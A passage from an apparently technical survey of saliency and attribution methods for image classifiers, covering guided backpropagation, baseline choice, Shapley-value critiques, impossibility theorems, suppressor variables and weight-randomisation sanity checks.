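Two older methods work back from a unit to the pixels but change what happens at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution starts from one active unit, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combines its rule with that of the ordinary gradient. An ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU that was off for this image. Deconvolution stops any negative signal on its way back, and guided backpropagation does both:

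| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures, but it is unclear what its numbers measure. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither altered method computes a true gradient. With faint signs at (0.2, 0.2), the small network's output rises one for one with each sign, but both altered methods score the signs 0 because the hidden unit lowers the output and the methods discard negative signals. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. They multiply it by Grad-CAM to get a map that is both detailed and specific to one class, but the product still lacks the signals that guided backpropagation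 discards.

### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline in the patient's case is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), every contribution is zero. In integrated gradients the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is 0, DeepLIFT has no differences to pass back, and for Shapley values, replacing a sign with its baseline value changes nothing. The model and the patient are the same as before, but the contributions now measure the difference between this patient's score and that of a patient with both signs, and those scores are equal.

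In real images too, a pixel that equals its baseline value always gets a contribution of 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that, with a black baseline, the map would therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background. Methods that remove parts of the input also need a baseline to fill the gap. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021), which describes a widely available set of attribution tools, lists occlusion and LIME alongside integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP as methods whose quality depends on the choice of baseline.

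Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", and if that picture were the baseline, the map would partly show the alteration. They recommend a black image for photographs. For text, they replace each word's vector with a list of zeros, though this isn't a valid input. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used the black background for handwritten digits, and for DNA either the usual frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

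A baseline can also take the calculation through images unlike any in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a straight line from an all-zero input may begin in such a region, where training has not constrained the gradients. The average input may be just as unlike the training data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a simplified weather-like system that circles around two centres, using its average state as the baseline. All the variables seemed unimportant near that average, as expected wherever *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is small, whatever the model does there.

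*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters on photographs, using 500 images and one network. It scored the maps with DiffID, which is based on adding and deleting the highlighted pixels, and where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's new method beat the ordinary one by 0.189 with the black baseline but by only 0.010 with the blurred one. Switching from the black baseline to the blurred one would have given most of the improvement without changing the method.

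Averaging over many baselines, usually drawn from the data, makes the result depend less on any single one. *FRInGe* (2026) calls this method expected gradients. If the patient's baseline is equally likely to be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), only (0, 0) produces any contribution, and each sign's average contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The two averages add up to 0.25, the difference between this patient's score and the average patient's. Averaging replaces an arbitrary baseline with a defined population, but someone still has to choose that population.

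### Output, resolution and sign

A map also depends on which output it explains. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine why a network classified a photograph of sheep as containing a cow as well. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white one. A map for only the top answer would have shown just one of these regions.

Even for one class, the score and the probability can give different maps. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. A pixel that raises every class's score by the same amount therefore appears on a map of the score but not on one of the probability. Probabilities also saturate. In their earlier paper, Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which a sigmoid converts the sum of two inputs to a probability, and both inputs have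 a baseline of zero. If one input is 100 and the other is zero, the first contributes 0.5 to the probability. If both are 100, each contributes only 0.25 to the probability but still contributes 100 to the score before the sigmoid. They recommend explaining the score before the sigmoid.

The resolution of a map limits what it can show. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid, which software smooths and enlarges to cover the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels across, so a small lesion can fit inside one. LIME's maps can't show detail smaller than the patches it hides. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", hiding patches can't explain why, because the colour is everywhere in the image.

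Scores can be positive or negative. Smilkov and colleagues found the signs useful for white digits on a black background. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite signs. But absolute values can hide information. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients for a retinal photograph were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them. They took this as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. Without the signs, the edge and the interior could look equally like evidence for disease. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows the signs by colouring evidence for a class red and evidence against it blue.

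A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and if the colour scale stretches to include them, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile.

Researchers usually make several of these choices together. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression and brain recordings, used integrated gradients with 100 points and two baselines, all zeros and random noise with the same mean and variance as the data. The researchers then averaged the absolute values over time, each person's recordings and repeated training runs to get one number per electrode. An electrode whose signal pushed the prediction up one moment and down the next would rank highly even if its total contribution was zero.

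### What the maps cost

| Method | Work for one map |
|---|---|
| CAM | One forward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Gradient, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | The same, plus a forward pass for the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
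| Occlusion | One forward pass for each position of the square |
| RISE and LIME | One forward pass for each random mask |
| Exact Shapley values | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes for *n* inputs |

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values need only the model's outputs, so they work even on a model whose weights are secret. The other methods need access to its internals. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to produce a LIME explanation of one image with Inception, Google's image network. Computers are faster now, but LIME still needs the same number of passes through the network.

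Computing exact Shapley values for single pixels takes too many runs of the network to be practical. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so adding them in just one order takes 10,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by running the model on a sample of subsets and fitting a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. LIME weights each sample by its closeness to the original input, while Kernel SHAP uses weights that make the fitted scores equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. Developers can also group pixels into patches. With 16 patches there are 65,536 subsets, few enough to try them all, but the map can't show differences within a patch.

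## What can be proved about saliency methods?

The methods in the previous section gave different scores for a patient with two signs of disease, even though the function was small enough to work out by hand. In a large network, nobody knows what the right scores would be. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the images, so they listed properties, called axioms, that every attribution method ought to have.

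### The axioms

Four axioms do most of the work in the case for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

| Axiom | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the change in output from the baseline | How to divide the total, and which baseline to use |
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets some credit. A feature that the function never depends on gets none | How to share the credit when several features differ |
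| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same map | What happens when networks agree only on realistic inputs |
| Linearity | The map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps | How to share credit between features that interact |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Consider two networks that compute

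max(0, *x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂) and max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − *x*₂)

The two networks give equal outputs as long as *x*₂ is never negative. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

The four axioms still allow many methods, because adding up gradients along any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input satisfies all four. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, also meet this condition, so the axioms don't determine which of the two methods to use.

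The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use. The patient's two signs each scored 0.5 with one baseline and 0 with another, and both results satisfy every axiom.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows how easily the choice of baseline goes unnoticed. It compares two digit classifiers that make the same predictions, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps for the two networks, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. With a black image as the baseline, the maps agreed. Implementation invariance does not prevent the disagreement, because the two networks are different functions of the numbers they receive.

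*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such differences to five choices: what counts as an absent feature, the baseline, the path, which altered inputs to sample, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. It concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### What Shapley values leave to the analyst

Once an analyst has decided how to treat absent features, the Shapley axioms allow only one set of scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that this uniqueness is less valuable than it seems. One of their objections is that, in the version of Shapley values that follows correlations in the data, if the data contain an exact copy of a feature, the scores depend on whether the analyst lists the copy separately.

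Suppose *A* and *B* are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model computes *A* × *B*. For a person with *A* = *B* = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0. Neither feature predicts anything without the other, so each gets a score of 0.5. If *C*, a copy of *B*, is listed as a third feature, *A* gets 2/3, while *B* and *C* get 1/6 each. The model's predictions haven't changed, but if *B* is a sensitive attribute such as race, its score has fallen by two thirds, and *B* and *C* together get only 1/3. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions.

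The version that changes features independently avoids this problem, but it tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, like the impossible pneumonia patients. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22.

They also question linearity, which the uniqueness proof requires. Linearity suits models that add up separate effects, but in other models the scores can be uninformative. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the second input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 1 percent.

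*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction, by the paper's definition, scores higher than a relevant one. All these examples use exact Shapley values, so a better approximation would not fix the problem.

### The impossibility theorem

Another of Kumar's examples has a single feature, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population:

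*f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)²

The average output is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. The maximum output is 2, so any change to *x* would lower the score, but this person might conclude from the Shapley value that raising *x* further would raise it.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this is a general problem. They consider a user who sees an attribution for one input and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed by up to some amount δ. The user has to decide between two possibilities, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The theorem has three conditions:

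- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means only that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends on its own function.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and bend freely elsewhere. Networks of ReLUs can do this.

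Suppose the input is *x* = 1, the baseline is 0 and the user cares about changes of up to 0.2. Consider three models with one feature:

| Model | Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 1 | Output at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises with slope 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Falls with slope −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Identical to A | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Completeness alone determines these attributions, because the single feature must receive the whole difference between the two outputs. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 and then falls to 0.8, but its attribution does not reflect the fall. Models A and C respond identically to every change the user cares about, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The general proof uses models that depend on only one of their many features. Linearity makes that feature's attribution the same as in the one-feature case, and Bilodeau and colleagues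 show that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

The theorem follows quickly. A user who sees an attribution of 1 can't tell A from B and must treat them alike. If the user answers "falls" with probability *q*, the answer is right with probability *q* for B and 1 − *q* for A. In the worst case over all the possible models, therefore,

chance of recognising a rise ≤ 1 − chance of recognising a fall

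A coin toss achieves this limit, with one half on each side.

"No better than guessing" thus describes the worst case. The methods might do better on trained networks than on model B, and Bilodeau and colleagues investigated this in two ways. They proved that, for random models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* and certain baselines, a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at *x* = 1 between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying the features that most affected it.

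Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it may seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read a map by regions. A method could fail on individual pixels and still find the right region.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be all of faithful, stable and complete when the features are closely correlated. The proof starts from Fisher and colleagues' point that equally good models can depend on different features. If two training runs produce models that each rely mainly on a different one of two correlated features, a ranking that stays the same across both runs must be wrong about one of the models.

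### Questions that a method can answer

The attributions can still be correct despite the theorem. In the table, 1 correctly measures how much the output of models A and B differs from its value at the baseline. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers an explanation of why this differs from what the user wanted to know. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network and differ mainly in where they fit it. The gradient uses an extremely small region around the input, SmoothGrad a wider cloud of noisy copies, and integrated gradients the line from a zero baseline. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion use different selections of partly hidden inputs. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this description.

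Han and colleagues then prove that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model can be accurate everywhere. If it is accurate in one region, there is another where its error is at least as large as the largest error that the best single linear approximation makes anywhere. A user should therefore first decide which changes to the input matter, then choose a method that fits the model over those changes. If the model is itself linear, one explanation can be accurate everywhere.

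Very small changes to the input are another exception. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the changes are small enough, the gradient perfectly distinguishes features that matter from those that don't, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail. How small the changes must be depends on how quickly the function's slope can change. A differentiable function with a slope of 1 at the input can start falling arbitrarily soon after it, but if the slope can change by at most 2 per unit, the function must keep rising for at least half a unit.

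*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general result for tabular data. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions for other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slope and curvature are limited. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. A map can therefore support conclusions about other inputs if a developer can show that the model is simple or smooth enough.

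The most direct solution is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change by more than *L* per unit of the feature, and the developer wants to know whether it changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* randomly chosen runs can detect such a change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

False alarms cannot occur, because if the output never changes, no run will show a change. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the change 92 percent of the time. These queries succeed where attributions fail because they measure the relevant outputs directly, while a complete attribution also depends on what the model does at a distant baseline. The limit *L* is still necessary, because without it the output could change within an arbitrarily narrow gap between the tested points.

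The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that may change in any combination, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs. But to check whether an X-ray model responds to one particular watermark in a given image, a developer needs only two runs, one with the watermark and one without.

### Class scores contain an arbitrary part

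A map of a class's score can highlight pixels that don't affect its probability, as mentioned above. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that score gradients can be changed at will without affecting the classifier's probabilities. The softmax function turns the scores *f*ᵢ into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

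Add the same function *g*(*x*) to every score. Both the numerator and the sum are then multiplied by exp(*g*(*x*)), which cancels:

exp(*f*ᵢ + *g*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ + *g*) = exp(*g*) exp(*f*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(*g*) Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)] = *p*ᵢ

Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but changes the gradient of each score to ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*x* + ∂*g*/∂*x*. For example, suppose a network takes two pixels as input and computes a cat score of 2*x*₁ and a dog score of 0. The gradient of the cat score is (2, 0). Adding 10*x*₂ to both scores changes it to (2, 10), so the saliency map now highlights the second pixel most, even though that pixel has no effect on whether the network answers "cat" or "dog".

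*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image network. After the alteration, maps of the scores tended to highlight the same upper left corner whatever the class, while maps of the probabilities did not change. The alteration was deliberate, and neither paper shows that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. But the usual training error depends only on the probabilities, so minimising it doesn't prevent these cases.

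Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps of ordinary networks often look sensible because the scores also reflect how typical an image is of its class. In experiments on small photographs, they trained one network to strengthen this property and another to weaken it. The second had the noisiest gradient maps, although its accuracy, at 75 percent, was close to the ordinary network's 78 percent. If they are right, a score gradient can outline a cat because that shape is typical of cats, even if the classifier uses something else to tell cats from dogs. They advise against explaining classifiers with score gradients.

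Switching to probabilities has drawbacks too. Probabilities saturate, which is why Shrikumar and colleagues recommended explaining the score before a sigmoid. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that gradients of the training error can change greatly while the error itself hardly changes. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) changes the error by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10.

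For a question such as "why cat rather than dog?", one can instead explain the difference between the two scores. The added function cancels, and the softmax doesn't flatten the difference. In a classifier with a single sigmoid output, the one score is already the difference between "yes" and "no". This objection therefore doesn't apply to Shrikumar's advice for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but it does for a network with separate scores for many classes.

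### A feature that only removes noise

As with the asthma rule, a correct attribution can suggest something false about the world. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a problem in which the target *z* is 1 or −1, and *d* is random noise unrelated to it. The model receives two features:

*x*₁ = *z* + *d*
*x*₂ = *d*

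By itself, the second feature, *x*₂, is useless for predicting *z*. But the model *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always right, because the noise cancels and leaves *z*. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable.

If *z* is 1 and *d* is 3, the features are 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give them contributions of 4 and −3, which add up to the output of 1. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general version, in which the two features share only part of their noise, and find that LIME, SHAP and several other methods also assign importance to the suppressor. If *x*₂ recorded only a third of the noise, the model would have to compute *x*₁ − 3*x*₂, giving the suppressor the larger weight.

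Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a failure of explanation. In their view, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether their reading is high for their age. A doctor who sees age highlighted could wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor, and a scientist could waste an experiment on it.

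Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, called Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data:

Cov(*x*₁, *x*₁ − *x*₂) = Cov(*z* + *d*, *z*) = 1
Cov(*x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂) = Cov(*d*, *z*) = 0

On the other reading, the original attributions were correct, and the doctor mistakenly took them to describe the disease. Changing *x*₂ from 3 to 4 while *x*₁ stays the same lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the model relies on *x*₂ by the definition used here. An engineer needs to know this because, if the sensor for *x*₂ failed and always returned zero, the output would be *z* + *d*, which includes all the noise. A map that gave *x*₂ no credit would not show this risk.

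Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question what "using" a feature means here. If the noise increases, both features increase and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters *x*₂ but not *x*₁, which never happens in the data. Both statements are true, but they describe different interventions, one on the source of the noise and the other on a single input to the model.

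The second reading better describes what a model relies on, since a score of zero for *x*₂ would be wrong about how the model responds to its inputs. But Haufe and colleagues are right that an auditor can't tell from the score alone why the model uses the feature. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. It may be favouring one sex, or it may be correcting another input, such as a test score that is biased against women. To find out which, the auditor also has to check in the data whether sex is related to job performance and whether the model's final scores differ between men and women. Even if the scores don't differ on average, changing the recorded sex on an application would still change its score.

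## Do saliency maps change when the model changes?

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of a suitable experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised an experiment that doesn't require knowing the right map. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if a method still produces the same map after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the map can't explain what the network learned.

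Some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Someone who sees a neat outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline would appear whatever the network had learned.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the weights one block at a time, starting at the output, until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps in Inception. After each step, they made a new saliency map of the same image and compared it with the original map. They also ran separate tests in which they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in all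 the others.

For a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network can memorise the shuffled labels, reaching over 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If training on these diagnoses leaves a scan's map unchanged, the map explains nothing about how the scan relates to its real diagnosis.

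They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
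|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |

The product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM failed as well.

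Multiplying by the input explains the last row. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and gradients 2, −1, 3 and −2. Gradient times input gives 0, 0, 3 and −2. If randomising the weights changes the gradients to −1, 2, −2 and 1, the new map is 0, 0, −2 and 1. With signs, the rank correlation between the two maps is −1, and over many random networks it would average zero. With absolute values it is 1, because the two dark pixels score 0 whatever the weights are. In Inception too, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the bird remained visible for several more steps. Integrated gradients therefore passes the test with signed values but does badly with absolute values. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified versions of gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation that remove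 much of the outline.

Even in an untrained network, a plain gradient can outline objects. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to whichever of the nine units around it are on. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the edge stands out, even if the filter is random.

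### Backward passes that redraw the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. A filter's ReLU is active only if the filter at least slightly resembles the image patch beneath it. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals from the output, so it adds up only active filters, each with a positive weight. Their random differences from the patch cancel, and what remains looks like the patch. The ordinary gradient gives about half the active filters a negative weight, so the resemblance also cancels, leaving noise.

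In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. But the map still hardly depends on which class it is computed for. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the maps differed much less with guided backpropagation than with the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

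When VGG-16 had trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it, the guided backpropagation map changed as more convolutional layers were trained. Training the final layers, which combine the evidence into classes, made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on learned weights, but mainly those in earlier layers. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change at any depth, which *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) attributes partly to an error in their code. Sixt and colleagues' own code still produced the same map when only the last layer was random.

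Sixt and colleagues found a related fault in versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that pass back only positive contributions. Suppose that two units have scores *a* and *b*, and that each step back through the network computes

new scores = (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

If the explanation for "cat" starts at (1, 0) and the one for "dog" at (0, 1), they become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which would look the same on a heatmap. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, repeated steps without negative weights always erase the starting point in this way. Steps with negative weights can avoid this. For example, a step that turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6) keeps the two as far apart as before.

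On 200 photographs, the affected methods gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT failed too. They suggest that few people noticed the fault because most test photographs contain a single object, so the map has no second object to highlight by mistake.

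*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show which input information the network uses, rather than scoring each part of the input. Even so, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

### When the right map would stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a faithful map might stay much the same when the network is randomised. In a picture of a handwritten digit, everything except the digit is blank. A random network may respond to the digit for that reason, while a trained network relies on it because it determines the answer. A faithful method could then highlight the digit in both networks.

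They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something that a random network responds to. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The classes were split into two groups, and the network had to name the object from the first group, here the espresso. In the maps they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. In another task, a digit appeared alone or with a rectangle or circle. Both methods highlighted the digit for a network trained to name digits and the added shape for one trained to name shapes.

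Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation can pass the test, and that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods. An advantage of their tasks is that the right map is known in advance, although they judged the maps by eye. The results are also consistent with Nie's account, because a network trained to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its convolutional layers, which guided backpropagation depends on. Comparing the maps for two classes in the same image and network is a harder test, which guided backpropagation failed in both Nie's and Sixt's experiments.

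### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a saliency map should depend on the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. Guided backpropagation maps change less than gradient maps, but they were clearly better at finding regions whose removal lowers the model's prediction.

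They trace part of this conflict to the similarity measure. For each pair of patches *A* and *B*, SSIM includes the factor

(2 × covariance of *A* and *B* + *C*) ÷ (variance of *A* + variance of *B* + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. If a method returned new random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM. A method that ignored the model completely would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps contain a lot of noise, which gives them an advantage. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may itself make gradients noisier, by making the network's function less smooth. In that case, some of the change that the test rewards comes from added noise.

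The order of randomisation matters too. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still work as trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the first group a positive effect on a unit above, then by Binder's theorem the second group has a larger effect only about 3 percent of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the class scores remained correlated with the originals and the map barely changed, as it should if the model still behaves in much the same way.

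*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, ran the test on 40 images of apple leaves. When only the classifier's final layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 when earlier blocks were randomised as well. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because low-level image structure determines much of its map, whatever the classifier has learned. But the earlier blocks had also learned from the training images, and the large drop when they were randomised suggests that the map depended on them.

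### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions to address these problems. The first randomises the network starting from the input end and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noise. Gradient methods did worse than before, but the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

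The second revision doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes when all the weights are random:

score = (entropy afterwards − entropy before) ÷ entropy before

The entropy is high if the map's scores are spread evenly over many values. Pure noise should score about zero on this test, since it is equally disordered before and after the model changes. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. However, in some settings random maps ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

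Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test did not come first in any of 16 comparisons, but neither revision ever scored above 0.74. The maps from all ten saliency methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passes if the test is a simple yes or no. Binder and colleagues recommend using it only as a yes-or-no test.

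The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical image model that produces its own maps. After randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests little change, but the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is misleading here because it is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and similar in size. For example, it is 0.995 for (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), which rank two patches in opposite orders. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism and reports rank correlation and edge directions instead.

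### Maps that change when the predictions don't

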